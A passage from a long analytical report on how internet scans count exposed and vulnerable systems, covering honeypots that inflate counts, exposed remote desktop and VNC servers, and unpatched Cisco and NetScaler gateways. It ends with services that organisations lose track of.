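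The share of false labels depends on the software, so the 95% figure does not apply to every flaw. Consider two hypothetical cases. In the first, 10,000 servers have an affected version of a program whose suppliers backport fixes. If 80% have the fix, 2,000 remain unpatched. If a quarter of those use the feature that contains the flaw, 500 are exploitable and 95% of the labels are false. In the second, 10,000 appliances have a flaw in the login page, and their manufacturer changes the version number with every fix. If one owner in ten has applied a workaround, 9,000 are exploitable and 10% of the labels are false.

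Ollama is a program for running language models on one's own computer. As with the appliances, a version number below the fixed one is a usable sign that the patch is missing, because Ollama's developers do not maintain separately patched old versions (*Ollama in the Wild*, 2026). Between 87% and 99% of the Ollama servers online on a given day return a readable version.

Huang and colleagues do not claim that their sample represents the 8,199 CVEs that Shodan tracks through banners. They think it likely that some of the other banner-based labels are more accurate and still useful.

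### Decoys in the count

Honeypots can greatly inflate a count because many of them imitate the software attackers look for. In *There Are Too Many Damn Honeypots*, Baines, of the security company VulnCheck, examined Shodan's results for Confluence, a program for sharing documents within an organisation. A common search returned about 241,000 hosts, one of which appeared to be a Confluence server, a network appliance and a storage device all at once. Baines filtered the results by features of a genuine Confluence server, then removed a large group that all returned the same session identifier, which a real server generates afresh for each visitor. About 4,200 hosts remained, so there were more than 50 honeypots for every apparently real server. The 4,200 may still include some very good honeypots.

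Decoys can also appear suddenly after a flaw becomes public. Until the end of January 2024, Censys saw about 26,000 hosts with Ivanti's Connect Secure VPN gateway. A week later it saw about 41,800, even though owners were under pressure to disconnect their gateways. Many of the new hosts ran the supposed gateway on several ports, and the names on their encryption certificates combined words from fixed lists. After removing the decoys, Censys counted 24,590 gateways on 19 February, about 6,000 of which appeared to run an affected version. None of the decoys reported a version, so they inflated the count of exposed gateways but not the count of vulnerable ones, which relied on version.

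A host that completes a full handshake can still be a decoy. In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) studied hosts that appeared to be industrial control systems and had completed a handshake with Censys. They classified 15% of about 140,000 hosts as honeypots in April 2024, and 25% of about 150,000 in January 2025. For one rare protocol, the April share was 92%. They looked for known honeypot signatures, unusually many open ports, and industrial equipment that appeared to be in a data centre. They correctly identified two honeypots that they had set up as a test. About a third of the suspected honeypots were low-confidence cases, and without them the overall April share would be about 10%.

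Some decoys imitate what scanners test for. Censys' *Unmasking Deception* describes hosts that appeared in September 2023 and returned hundreds of software names and page titles copied from Nuclei templates. Their creator apparently wanted each host to trigger as many Nuclei tests as possible. Censys had seen more than 27,000 of them by the end of the month.

Honeypots could account for some of the vulnerable endpoints that the Delft team found and Shodan did not, because the team kept honeypots in its sample and treated them as genuinely vulnerable. The team reports that Shodan identified only one honeypot among the 69,369 addresses collected for the payload-based CVEs, but Shodan may have missed others. When Mladenov and colleagues tried Shodan's honeypot-scoring service on their own honeypots, the service returned error messages.

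### How to read an exposure count

Four questions help to interpret any published count:

1. What did the scanner count? The number may refer to addresses, services or organisations, and to everything reachable or only to systems with a particular flaw.
2. How did it detect the flaw? If it used the version, check whether suppliers backport fixes and whether the flaw depends on an optional feature. If it used a test, ask what could block the request.
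3. When did it scan? A count from before a patch came out cannot show how many systems remain unpatched, and old records may describe services that have gone.
4. Did anyone remove decoys and duplicates, and how?

Censys counted 6,000 Ivanti gateways that appeared to run an affected version on 19 February 2024, after removing the decoys it could recognise. That number would be too low if many vulnerable gateways hid their version. It would also overstate how many gateways were exploitable if many owners had applied Ivanti's workaround.

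## How much remote desktop is exposed, and whose is it?

In April 2026 the security company Forescout reported that Shodan's index included more than 1.8 million servers that accept RDP connections from anyone on the internet. Another 1.6 million accept Virtual Network Computing (VNC), a similar protocol that works on many operating systems. Forescout could link only about 5% of the RDP servers to an industry. The other 95% include rented cloud machines, home computers, decoys and an unknown number of servers belonging to small firms like Fennick.

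### What a stranger finds

A stranger who connects to Fennick's accounts computer can see, before logging in, its security mode and its encryption certificate, which often contains the computer's name. Shadowserver includes both in its reports to network owners. To log in, the stranger can guess a password or use a stolen one.

Attackers constantly try to guess the passwords of servers with exposed RDP. For *Remote Desktop Protocol*, the security company Sophos left a server online with RDP open for 15 days. It received just over 2 million failed logins from 999 addresses, about three every two seconds. The attackers tried 137,500 different usernames, but more than 40% of the attempts used "administrator". In most of the break-ins through exposed RDP that Sophos has investigated, the intruder had guessed the administrator account's password.

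Microsoft studied 45,000 machines with RDP open to the internet and found that about 0.08% of password-guessing attacks succeeded, according to Security Affairs' *Microsoft report*. It counted a run of guesses as one attack, and these runs lasted two or three days on average. An attacker who has the Fennick contractor's leaked password needs only one attempt.

Some servers also have an unpatched flaw that lets an attacker in without a password. BlueKeep, from 2019, is the best-known example, and Forescout notes that ransomware groups and Iran-sponsored attackers have used it. But Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020) reports that attempts to guess passwords on the security company's honeypots outnumbered BlueKeep attempts by orders of magnitude. Microsoft patched a new flaw of this type, CVE-2026-56190, in July 2026. An attacker can exploit it over the network without logging in and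 without any action by a user, according to Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Security Update Review* (2026).

Network-level authentication (NLA) requires users to log in before Windows opens a desktop session. Without a valid login, an attacker can't reach the code that contains the BlueKeep vulnerability. In 2020, 92% of the RDP servers in Rapid7's survey used NLA, and Rapid7 suggests this helped prevent the damage that many had predicted from BlueKeep. But NLA doesn't stop an attacker who has guessed or stolen a valid password.

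Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a code from the user's phone. Shadowserver recommends it together with lockouts, which block an account after repeated failed logins. Lockouts slow password guessing but don't help against a stolen password that works the first time.

A gateway takes the remote desktop off the public internet. Staff log in to a VPN or similar system first and open the remote desktop from there, so a stranger's connection never reaches the Windows computer. The gateway itself is still exposed, and Forescout says many ransomware groups now prefer to get in through flaws in edge devices.

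### How soon attackers notice

Login attempts on the Sophos server began less than a minute after it went online. Sophos' *RDP Exposed* reports an earlier test in which attackers found the first of ten decoys in 84 seconds and the last within 15 hours. Durumeric and colleagues found that Shodan typically took more than three days to list a new remote desktop, so attackers who run their own scans can find a server long before Shodan lists it.

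A few machines can do much of this scanning. GreyNoise (2026) recorded RDP scans for 48 hours between 5 and 7 April 2026 and traced 49.7% of them to 21 IP addresses on one hosting company's network, with the rest coming from 3,644 other sources. On 7 April alone, the 21 addresses sent 1.86 million of the 2.75 million scans (67.4%). Traffic from this network reached GreyNoise's newly deployed sensors almost immediately, and GreyNoise concluded that the scanners find newly reachable computers within minutes. The new sensors could have exaggerated the surge in scans, but it held up in five separate checks.

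The 21 addresses mostly scanned for targets. Over the 48 hours, GreyNoise recorded about 1.83 million of their scans, compared with fewer than 58,000 password-guessing sessions from the whole network. The addresses also tried the three ports above the standard one. The scans fell to 1,795 on 8 April and stopped on 9 April. The same network had produced a similar burst in March.

GreyNoise's sensors detect attempts but can't show how many real computers the attackers got into. The volume of guessing is very high even without this network's April surge. GreyNoise's *Weekly Intel OnePager 020926* (2026) reports 29.9 million RDP password guesses in one week of February, up from 14 million the week before. At the rate Sophos measured, Fennick's remote desktop would have received more than 5 million guesses during the contractor's six weeks.

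### What the exposed servers run

Forescout's breakdown by Windows version covers about 1.62 million of the RDP servers:

| Version | Servers | Share | Still supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 10 | 680,487 | 42% | Only with extended updates |
| Windows Server 2022 | 443,717 | 27% | Yes |
| Windows 11 | 208,725 | 13% | Yes |
| Windows 8 or Server 2012 | 161,544 | 10% | No |
| Windows Server 2012 | 91,678 | 6% | No |
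| Windows Server 2008 | 25,519 | 2% | No |
| Others | 5,611 | Under 1% | No |

About 18% of these servers run versions that Microsoft no longer supports. Normal support for Windows 10 ended in October 2025. Owners can enrol in extended security updates, but a scan can't show which owners have enrolled.

The Windows 10 figure is probably too high. The table has no row for Windows Server 2016 or 2019, which are both widely used and were still supported in April 2026. They share build numbers with some releases of Windows 10, so a scanner that relies on the build number can't tell them apart. The row "Windows 8 or Server 2012" shows the same problem. If many of the 680,487 machines are servers, fewer than 42% have lost normal support.

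More than 19,000 of the 1.8 million RDP servers, about 1%, were still vulnerable to BlueKeep. In March 2020 Shodan put the share at 8%. The share fell partly because owners patched their servers and partly because they replaced many of the machines running Windows 7, Server 2008 and older versions, which BlueKeep affects. The 19,000 may also leave out unpatched servers that enforce NLA, since a scanner without a password usually can't test them for the flaw.

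### VNC screens without a password

Almost 60,000 of the 1.6 million VNC servers had authentication turned off, so anyone who connected could use whatever was on the screen. More than 670 of them showed control panels for industrial equipment. Some of these may be honeypots, since Forescout says its overall counts include them and doesn't report removing any from this figure.

In February 2026 an attack group called the Infrastructure Destruction Squad shared a tool that scans for RDP, VNC and industrial protocols and takes screenshots of what it finds. The tool's code listed 50 addresses. When Forescout checked them on 20 March, 32 were online and 19 of those exposed VNC. The group also published a video of what it said was a compromised groundwater pumping station in Israel, and offered to sell access to an industrial control system in Czechia.

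Forescout also found VNC servers that someone had already broken into. A botnet (a network of hijacked machines) called REDHEBERG leaves an advertisement for its services on the victim's screen, where Shodan can record it. About 16,000 devices showed the advertisement on 21 February, and almost 40,000 did a month later. Forescout says the botnet exploits servers with authentication turned off. If all the infected devices were among the 60,000, the botnet had taken over roughly two-thirds of them. Shodan has also recorded ransom notes on some RDP login screens.

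### Whose servers they are

To find out who might own the exposed servers, Forescout checked which network each was on. Large organisations often run their own networks, each with a registered number, and a Stanford data set called ASdb assigns many of these networks to industries. Forescout excluded servers on the networks of internet providers and hosting companies because their customers could be in any industry.

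| | RDP | VNC |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in Shodan | 1.8 million | 1.6 million |
| Linked to an industry | 91,000 (5%) | 29,000 (2%) |
| Largest sector | Retail, 32% | Education, 28% |
| Second largest | Services, 23% | Services, 22% |

The sector percentages come from ITPro's *Researchers warn millions of RDP and VNC servers are wide open*. They are shares of the 91,000 RDP servers and the 29,000 VNC servers, so retail's 32% of the RDP total is about 29,000 servers. The percentages probably over-represent organisations large enough to run their own networks, and a sector can rank high because it has many such organisations. Ranking sectors by risk would require knowing how many organisations each has and how well they protect their logins.

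Forescout says that most of the networks belong to internet providers or hosting companies and that many honeypots are likely to be on them, but it doesn't estimate how many. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Internet-Facing VNC Servers Expose ICS/OT* instead says that Forescout found the majority to be "honeypots, ISPs, and hosting providers", which makes the remaining servers sound less important than they may be.

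Fennick would be among the unidentified 95%, because its accounts computer's address is registered to its internet provider. Rapid7's 2020 survey gives some idea of who else is in that group. About a quarter of the RDP servers it found were in the cloud networks it examined, where customers use RDP to operate rented machines. Other users included small businesses on ordinary business connections, shops that manage their tills remotely, and people who wanted to reach their home computers. The address alone doesn't show whether a server is a rented test machine, where a break-in may gain an attacker very little, or a shop's till or accounts computer, where a break-in could lead to the rest of the business.

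Industrial equipment has the same problem. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) found that about 70% of roughly 134,000 exposed industrial hosts were on consumer and mobile networks. Registration records for these networks often name the telecoms company, so researchers may have no reliable way to warn whoever operates the equipment.

Starting from a list of organisations avoids much of this difficulty. The Russian security company BI.ZONE checked companies in Russia and found RDP reachable from the internet at 18% of them, according to Российская газета's *Открытые базы данных нашли у тысяч российских организаций* (2026). This is a share of organisations, so a company with 50 exposed desktops counts once. The companies BI.ZONE checked may also differ from Russian companies in general. Still, 18% is too high to dismiss exposed RDP as mostly a matter of homes and decoys.

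### Has exposure fallen?

Published counts of RDP servers have more than halved since 2017, although they come from different scanners. Counts also depend heavily on the method. Rapid7's *Remote Desktop Protocol Exposure* (2017) found 11 million addresses with the standard RDP port open, but only 4.1 million responded as RDP servers. In 2022, Shadowserver's *Hello IPv6 Scanning World* reported over 3.2 million RDP servers on IPv4.

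| Date | Source | RDP servers | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Rapid7 | 4.1 million | Internet-wide scan of the standard port |
| 2020 | Rapid7 | 3.98 million | Internet-wide scan |
| July 2022 | Shadowserver | Over 3.2 million | Scan of the standard port, IPv4 only |
| April 2026 | Forescout | 1.8 million | Search of Shodan's index |

In Shodan's own series, which runs from 2017 to March 2020, the number of exposed remote desktops rose after Microsoft announced BlueKeep in May 2019, then dropped sharply in August, when Microsoft disclosed related flaws in newer versions of Windows. It grew again in March 2020 as companies sent staff home. Shodan at first overstated that growth because it counted IPv6 addresses in the March figure but not in earlier ones.

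The fall from 3.2 million to 1.8 million could partly reflect the switch from Shadowserver to Shodan. In the comparison by Durumeric and colleagues, about 68% of Shodan's entries were live and distinct, which would reduce the 1.8 million to about 1.2 million. Shodan also listed 80% of the live services on the ten busiest ports and 40% on the next 90. Adjusting for those missing services would raise the total to about 1.5 million if the standard RDP port is in the first group, or 3.1 million if it is in the second. These rates are averages across all services and may not hold for RDP. Exposure has probably fallen since 2022, but the drop could be anything from a few per cent to about half.

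IPv6 adds a little to these totals. Shadowserver found about 22,000 RDP servers on IPv6 in July 2022 by scanning a list of known addresses. Only about 1,500 of their certificates also appeared in its IPv4 scans, so many of these machines may be reachable only over IPv6. A company that checks only its IPv4 addresses would miss them.

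## How many VPN gateways and firewalls are exposed and unpatched?

When a serious flaw in a popular edge appliance becomes public, scans can find tens of thousands of unpatched devices. Shadowserver counted more than 28,000 Citrix NetScaler appliances vulnerable to one flaw in August 2025, and more than 45,000 Cisco firewalls vulnerable to a different pair of flaws in early October. About two-thirds of the Cisco firewalls were still vulnerable in mid-November. These counts can't be added up to get a worldwide total, because they come from different dates and the same device can have several flaws.

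### Why edge appliances are different

Fennick's IT manager could close the remote desktop without affecting anyone, but the VPN gateway has to stay reachable because staff connect to it from home.

The gateway also connects to the office network. A compromised edge appliance is therefore a "direct and often stealthy entry point", according to Unit 42's *September 2025 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Affecting Cisco Software*. The training institute SANS quotes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as saying that edge devices attract attackers because these devices reach far into a network and connect to the systems that manage staff identities. An intruder who controls Fennick's gateway may be able to collect passwords as employees type them.

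Such an intruder can be hard to notice. Manufacturers usually lock an appliance's operating system, so the owner can't install the endpoint security software that monitors ordinary computers for signs of a break-in. Unit 42 reports that in the 2025 attacks on Cisco firewalls, the intruders also stopped the devices from logging what they did.

Pre-authentication flaws, which an attacker can exploit without logging in, matter most on these devices. Strong passwords and multi-factor login don't help against them. *Eclypsium flags 1,051 CVEs in infrastructure advisories* (Salivio, 2026) reports that an attacker could exploit only 40 of the 1,051 CVEs (about 4%) remotely and without a login in the August 2026 edition of the security company Eclypsium's monthly review of network and server equipment. Shadowserver concentrates its checks on flaws of this kind, and on sets of flaws that attackers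 can combine to the same effect.

### From device to label

Shadowserver and Censys identify an appliance by its fingerprint, then check its version or send a test request. For one older NetScaler flaw, Shadowserver reads the version from the VPN login page. For a Fortinet flaw, it uses the version "where possible", so its count excludes devices whose version is hidden.

Suppose 10,000 gateways of one model are online, 8,000 show their version, and 2,000 of those run a version with the flaw. A version-based scan reports 2,000 vulnerable gateways. If the 2,000 gateways that don't show a version have been patched at the same rate, another 500 are unpatched, and the true total is 2,500.

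A scan can sometimes identify a device without showing whether it is patched. This is true of MegaRAC, software that administrators use to control servers remotely, so Shadowserver reports every copy it finds online and separately tags those it is less sure are MegaRAC.

### Cisco firewalls, autumn 2025

In May 2025, several government agencies asked Cisco to help investigate attacks on its firewalls, according to Cisco (2025). On 25 September, Cisco disclosed the two flaws the attackers had used in its ASA and FTD firewall software. One allowed them to run their own programs on the device, and the other gave them extra rights. The attacks had therefore begun about four months before most owners knew there was anything to fix.

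The same day, CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to secure their Cisco firewalls within 24 hours. Agencies had to find every such device, check it for signs of compromise, disconnect any that Cisco no longer supported and update the rest.

The first counts measured different things. *Cisco ASA Zero-Day*, by Criminal IP, which runs a scanning service, gives a headline figure of 90,000 exposed FTD devices. Shadowserver counted more than 45,000 devices that it judged vulnerable. The difference between the two figures doesn't show how many owners had patched by then, because the two organisations scan differently and Criminal IP's figure doesn't cover ASA.

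Cybersecurity Dive, citing Shadowserver's data, reported that more than 19,000 of the vulnerable devices were in the United States and more than 2,700 were in the UK. Japan, Germany and Russia came next, and every other European country had fewer than 1,000.

By mid-November, about six weeks after the first count, Shadowserver's total had fallen from more than 45,000 to just over 30,000. A steady decline of 6.5% a week would produce that result:

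45,000 × 0.935⁶ ≈ 30,000

At this rate, half the devices would be gone after ten weeks, and a tenth would remain after about eight months, in June 2026. The real decline was probably less regular. The quickest owners had patched before the first count, so the counts exclude what may have been the steepest part of the decline. Owners who still haven't patched after six weeks are likely to be slower than average, or unaware that they have the device, which would make the later decline slower than the formula predicts.

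On 5 November Cisco learned of a new attack that makes unpatched firewalls restart unexpectedly, which could repeatedly cut off a company's remote staff.

In November CISA warned that federal agencies had not fully patched their firewalls, though some owners may have thought they had finished, and it published tables of the correct software versions. According to SANS, CISA told the agencies to update all their ASA and Firepower devices, not only the public-facing ones. Shadowserver's count of 30,000 leaves out the internal devices because an internet scan can't detect them.

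### What makes a count fall

The count of vulnerable devices falls when owners patch, replace or unplug them. It also falls when owners block the scanner or hide the version number, though those devices may still be vulnerable.

Researchers need to follow many flaws over time to separate these causes and to learn whether owners of Cisco devices were typical, because two counts of one product can't show either. The 2026 State of the Internet report (Censys, 2026) includes a long-running study of how exposure changes after a CVE becomes public and after CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have used. The study covers how quickly exposure changes and where it persists despite continued warnings and attacks. It measures observable exposure, so it would record a change whether an owner switched a gateway off or hid it from Censys.

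### NetScaler, March 2026

NetScaler appliances distribute traffic among a company's servers, and many also serve as gateways for remote staff. On 23 March 2026 Citrix disclosed CVE-2026-3055, which lets an attacker without an account read parts of an appliance's memory. The memory can contain passwords or the tokens that keep users logged in.

Shadowserver found more than 30,000 NetScaler ADC appliances, which distribute traffic, and more than 2,300 NetScaler Gateways online, according to the security news site Secure Blink, which added that the number at risk was unclear. Scanners had trouble establishing that number because the flaw affects only appliances that act as a SAML identity provider, which confirms users' identities to other systems so that staff log in once for everything. A version number doesn't show whether an appliance has this role, but Censys' *March 26 Advisory* explains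 that administrators can check in the appliance's settings.

Rapid7 thinks the vulnerable set-up is probably very common among organisations that use single sign-on, though it is not the default. If between a third and two-thirds of the 32,300 appliances had it, about 10,800 to 21,500 were exploitable before anyone patched, and a count based only on software versions could have been up to three times too high.

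For an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-7775, heise online's *More than 28.000 Netscaler instances vulnerable to Citrix Bleed 3* (2025) reports that Shadowserver found over 28,200 vulnerable appliances on 26 August 2025, with more than 10,000 in the United States and 4,300 in Germany. The total is 87% of the number online seven months later. The number online may have changed in between, but a high share is to be expected around disclosure, when few owners have had a chance to patch.

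Owners had little time to patch in March either. The flaw was published on 23 March and listed as exploited on 30 March, according to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database. Organisations that run their own appliances had to patch them themselves. Citrix had already updated the ones it manages for customers, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability impacting Citrix NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway* (2026).

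### NetScaler, September 2026

Six months later, on 27 September, Citrix confirmed that attackers were exploiting two more pre-authentication flaws as zero-days, meaning before a patch was available. CVE-2026-88771 works on any unpatched appliance with default settings, while CVE-2026-88772 requires an optional protocol, DTLS, to be enabled.

Attackers had been exploiting CVE-2026-88772, a NetScaler vulnerability, since at least early September, according to *Suspected state-sponsored hackers exploited NetScaler zero-day since early September (CVE-2026-88772)* (Zorz, 2026). Incident responders at Mandiant and Google knew of dozens of affected organisations in North America and Europe, including governments, banks and telecoms companies. The attackers installed web shells and a tool for routing their own traffic through the gateway.

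The attacks spread quickly once details were public. Zorz (2026) reports in *NetScaler zero-day exploitation escalates into mass attacks (CVE-2026-88771)* that GreyNoise recorded a failed attempt on one of its decoys on 24 September, three days before the disclosure. By 29 September, the security company watchTowr had published an analysis with working exploit code. Another company, Lupovis, saw attacks on its own decoys within minutes of publication, from attackers trying every appliance they could find.

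| Flaws | Public disclosure | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco ASA and FTD | 25 September 2025 | Since May 2025 |
| NetScaler CVE-2026-3055 | 23 March 2026 | By 30 March 2026 |
| NetScaler CVE-2026-88771 | 27 September 2026 | By 24 September 2026 |
| NetScaler CVE-2026-88772 | 27 September 2026 | Since early September 2026 |

In every row except the second, an owner who patched on the day of disclosure would have been too late to stop the first attacks. Fast patching helps mainly against the mass attacks that follow, which in September began within two days. At the rate of the Cisco decline, owners would have fixed only about 2% of their appliances in that time. Even at ten times that rate, more than 80% would still have been vulnerable when the mass attacks began.

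Reports of the September attacks describe victims and attempts, so they don't show how fast NetScaler owners reacted. Some probably reacted faster than owners of Cisco devices had. *Mass exploitation of Citrix NetScaler* (Jones, 2026) reports that government agencies and security suppliers contacted organisations directly over the weekend and urged them to disable their systems at once. A scan on the following Monday could have shown a sharp fall in exposed appliances, but some of those taken offline would return, patched or not, when their owners needed remote access again.

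*Exploitation of Citrix NetScaler Zero-Day Hits Appliances Patched Days Earlier* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that attackers exploited another zero-day, CVE-2026-88779, on appliances that had been fully patched days earlier. A scan for the September flaws would have counted these appliances as fixed.

### Waiting for the manufacturer

Appliances contain a lot of open-source software. When its developers fix a flaw, each manufacturer has to build the fix into its own firmware before owners can install it.

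Eclypsium's November 2026 report covers 373 advisories that 23 manufacturers published between 15 October and 19 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Your Firewall’s Worst Bugs Aren’t Even Its Vendor’s Code* (2026). Thirty-eight of them announced fixes for flaws listed in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. In 33 of those 38, the flaw was in a bundled third-party component, mostly PHP, Node.js or OpenSSH.

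Manufacturers can take weeks to release fixes. On 26 October, CISA listed two PHP flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that attackers have since used against firewalls. On 20 November, fixes were still partial or missing for affected products from seven manufacturers, including Fortinet, Juniper and Siemens. PHP's developers had published another 18 advisories on 19 November, each of which could begin another wait for manufacturers' fixes.

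The 33 of 38 figure counts advisories, so it could exaggerate how often attackers get in through bundled components. If ten manufacturers use PHP, one PHP flaw can produce ten advisories, while a flaw in Cisco's own code produces an advisory only from Cisco. A listing in CISA's catalogue also shows only that attackers have exploited the component somewhere, not necessarily in every appliance that contains it. The figure does show that the manufacturers share a dependency, so one flaw can leave owners of many makes waiting for a patch at the same time.

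This makes scan counts harder to interpret. A version-based check compares a device's firmware with the first fixed version, so it can't work until the manufacturer releases one. Fennick's gateway could be running the newest firmware and still have a flaw that the component's developers fixed a month ago.

The volume of patches is growing too. The August review covered 118 advisories and 1,051 CVEs. The November review covered more than three times as many of each, although its five-week period may have been slightly longer. Fortinet contributed to the increase with October updates that fixed a batch of flaws AI models had found.

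### Devices that no longer get patches

An appliance whose manufacturer has ended support will never get a fix for a new flaw, so it stays in the count of vulnerable devices until its owner replaces or disconnects it. If a tenth of the exposed devices with a given flaw are unsupported, patching alone can't reduce the count below a tenth of its original size.

In February 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which requires US federal civilian agencies to remove unsupported edge devices. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* sets out the main steps:

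- Agencies must immediately update the devices that they can, unless this would break a mission-critical function.
- Within three months they must make an inventory of the devices they have that are on CISA's list of unsupported equipment.
- Within a year they must take devices that had already passed their end-of-support dates off their networks and replace them.
- Within 18 months the requirement extends to all the unsupported devices that they have identified.

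The deadlines span 24 months, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*. Replacing a firewall takes money and planning, so a year may be realistic, but attackers can use the device during that time. The emergency directive on Cisco firewalls was stricter because attacks were under way. It required agencies to disconnect unsupported devices as part of the immediate response.

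Neither directive binds private companies or state governments, which get only advice, so a small firm like Fennick may keep a gateway until it breaks. One example of that advice is a joint fact sheet published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, and backed by the UK's NCSC among others. It warns that state-sponsored attackers use unsupported load balancers, firewalls, routers and VPN gateways to get into networks and stay there.

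### The login page and the management page

Fennick's gateway has a login page and a management page. Employees log in from home, so the login page has to be on the internet. The IT manager uses the management page to change settings and add accounts, and can do that from the office. If the management page is also open to the internet, a scanner may list one gateway with two exposed services, but a count of gateways would be the same whether or not that page was open.

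Published NetScaler totals therefore mostly count devices that are online on purpose. A large total shows how many organisations a new flaw could affect, but not that the devices' owners have been careless. An exposed management page, by contrast, is usually a mistake, even on a fully patched device. Shadowserver, for example, says that MegaRAC, the server management software, should not be on the public internet at all.

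Management systems are also more valuable to an attacker when they control many devices. In its August review, Eclypsium noted growing concern about systems that manage fleets of firewalls, routers and switches. By November, its list of urgent patches included one for a vulnerability in Arista's VeloCloud Orchestrator, a central management system, that attackers had exploited as a zero-day.

Until a patch is available, ThreatRoundup advises owners to make management pages reachable only from inside the network or through a VPN. This takes little effort and removes one way in, but it doesn't protect the login page. The attack requests for CVE-2026-88771 went to NetScaler's login function, which remote staff need. The November list also included a SonicWall flaw that lets attackers bypass multi-factor login on some VPNs. If a flaw like that has no patch yet, the owner has to choose between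 leaving the gateway on and cutting off remote staff.

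## What do organisations leave exposed without knowing it?

Fennick's IT manager knows about the VPN gateway and can decide whether to leave it on, but nobody at the company knows about the test server, so nobody will patch it or notice last winter's break-in. *Current Challenges of Cyber Threat and Vulnerability Identification Using Public Enumerations* (2022) warns that organisations may patch the systems they know about and leave unknown ones completely unpatched. If five of a company's 50 servers are missing from its records, the IT manager can truthfully report that every server on the list is up to date even though a tenth of the company's servers are unpatched.

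### How people lose track of a service

People easily forget a service once the person who set it up has moved on. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) gives the example of the credit-reporting company Equifax, whose staff lost track of an old installation of Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications. Acquisitions have a similar effect. If Fennick bought a smaller foundry, it would also get the foundry's old web server and remote logins, and the only person who could list them might be a technician who left before the sale.

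According to Censys, CISA warned in July 2026 that operators, suppliers and installers sometimes fit cellular modems to industrial equipment without documenting them. An organisation that scans only its own office addresses would miss such a modem because its address is on a mobile network.

Some services come bundled with products bought for other reasons. For example, a company that rents a server for its website may also get a file-transfer service that is already switched on. In other cases, a team installs a tool without telling the IT department, which Censys calls "shadow AI" when the tool is an AI one. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*, notes that AI coding assistants let developers set up new software in an afternoon, often with permissive settings.

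An organisation can also leave a subdomain in place after shutting down the system it points to. Suppose Fennick cancels a rented cloud site but leaves the subdomain pointing to it. If the cloud company lets another customer claim the same resource, that customer can publish pages on Fennick's subdomain.

### From an address to an owner

An outsider mapping a company usually starts with its domain names. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026), a study of 129 organisations, started with their main domains and collected subdomains from public sources such as certificate transparency logs. The researchers then took open ports and CVEs from Shodan's existing records and looked for subdomains that pointed to unclaimed cloud resources.

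Finding the owner of an unknown address is harder. Regional registries publish who holds each block of addresses they allocate, which works well for organisations large enough to have their own block. *Risky Business* (2019) reports that by 2015 the security-ratings company Bitsight had matched 1.8 billion IPv4 addresses to 36,982 organisations, partly by searching registries and routing data by hand. That is an average of about 49,000 each. Fennick has four addresses, and the registries list none of them under its name.

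Registration records can also be misleading. *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (2017) notes that the company routing traffic to an address isn't always the one hosting the machine. Addresses change holders too, so someone who checks an old scan result against today's records may attribute it to the wrong organisation. *Back-to-the-Future Whois* (2022) introduced a service for looking up who held an address in the past.

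Certificates help when they contain a recognisable name. But *ROI* (2022) cites studies in which about 70% of certificates were domain-validated, meaning the issuer checks only that the applicant controls the domain and puts no information about the applicant in the certificate. If the former employee had registered a new domain for the test shop, its certificate would not mention Fennick.

The page itself may show a logo, a company name or a privacy policy that identifies the owner. But a default page shows none of these, and a fraudster can copy a logo.

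Because each clue can fail, researchers combine them. *Epidemic?* (2021), a study of German hospitals, combined scan results with registration, routing, certificate and location data. An outsider can still miss services that another company runs on an organisation's behalf. *Towards AI-enabled Cyber Threat Assessment in the Health Sector* (2024) reports that these are difficult to find automatically, although the health organisations remain liable for them.

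The French researchers checked every candidate finding by hand. They discarded keys that were meant to be public, data that organisations had published deliberately, and misleading responses from services that sit between websites and their visitors.

### Two lists that disagree

Fennick's own records and an outsider's map would overlap only partly:

| Machine | In Fennick's records? | Can an outsider link it to Fennick? |
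|---|---|---|
| Website | Yes | Yes, by its domain name |
| VPN gateway | Yes | Yes, by the company name on the login page |
| Accounts computer | Yes, as an ordinary office PC | Perhaps, if its address is next to the gateway's |
| Test server | No | Yes, if its certificate names Fennick's domain |

The outsider might also include a machine that isn't Fennick's, such as another customer's server at an address Fennick once rented.

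Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft and other companies sell products that use internet-wide scans to show customers what they have online, including systems they may not know about (*Ten Years of ZMap*, 2024). These companies have a commercial interest in finding many unknown systems. An independent measurement would need a complete list of each organisation's systems, and Price and colleagues say the lack of such a list is the main obstacle to judging commercial maps of those systems.

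Research on a large university network comes closest to measuring what organisations expose without knowing it. *A Survey on Enterprise Network Security* (2023) reports that domain names identified the role of fewer than 10% of the active machines, and that the network's managers mostly did not know what the rest did. This shows that an organisation can have a list of its machines without knowing which ones matter. It doesn't show that the unidentified machines were forgotten or exposed, because the managers could see that they were active and many may have been unreachable from the internet. A university also probably has less control over what people connect than a company does.

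*The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that exposed servers running the oldest versions of four business products are probably abandoned. The evidence is indirect and comes from Censys, which followed the products, including Microsoft SharePoint and the file-transfer software Cleo, from January 2024 to May 2026. For all four, the oldest versions' share of exposed servers changed by about one percentage point or less. By contrast, the share of one middle-aged version of Telerik Report Server fell by 52.9 points.

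Owners who were paying attention could upgrade quickly. Before late October 2024, a median of 1.9% of the Cleo servers that Censys saw again had upgraded each month. The rate rose to 38.4% after the disclosure of a critical flaw, and 63% had upgraded by January 2025, after reports of attacks.

The stable share of the oldest versions is weaker evidence than it looks. If a version started with 2% of the servers, a fall of one percentage point would halve its share. The share can also stay stable while some old servers disappear and others come online from outdated installation images.

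### Four large counts

Censys has also published counts of four kinds of exposed system that organisations often overlook:

| What Censys counted | Number | Where most of it seems to be |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts running FTP | 5.95 million, April 2026 | Hosting companies and broadband networks |
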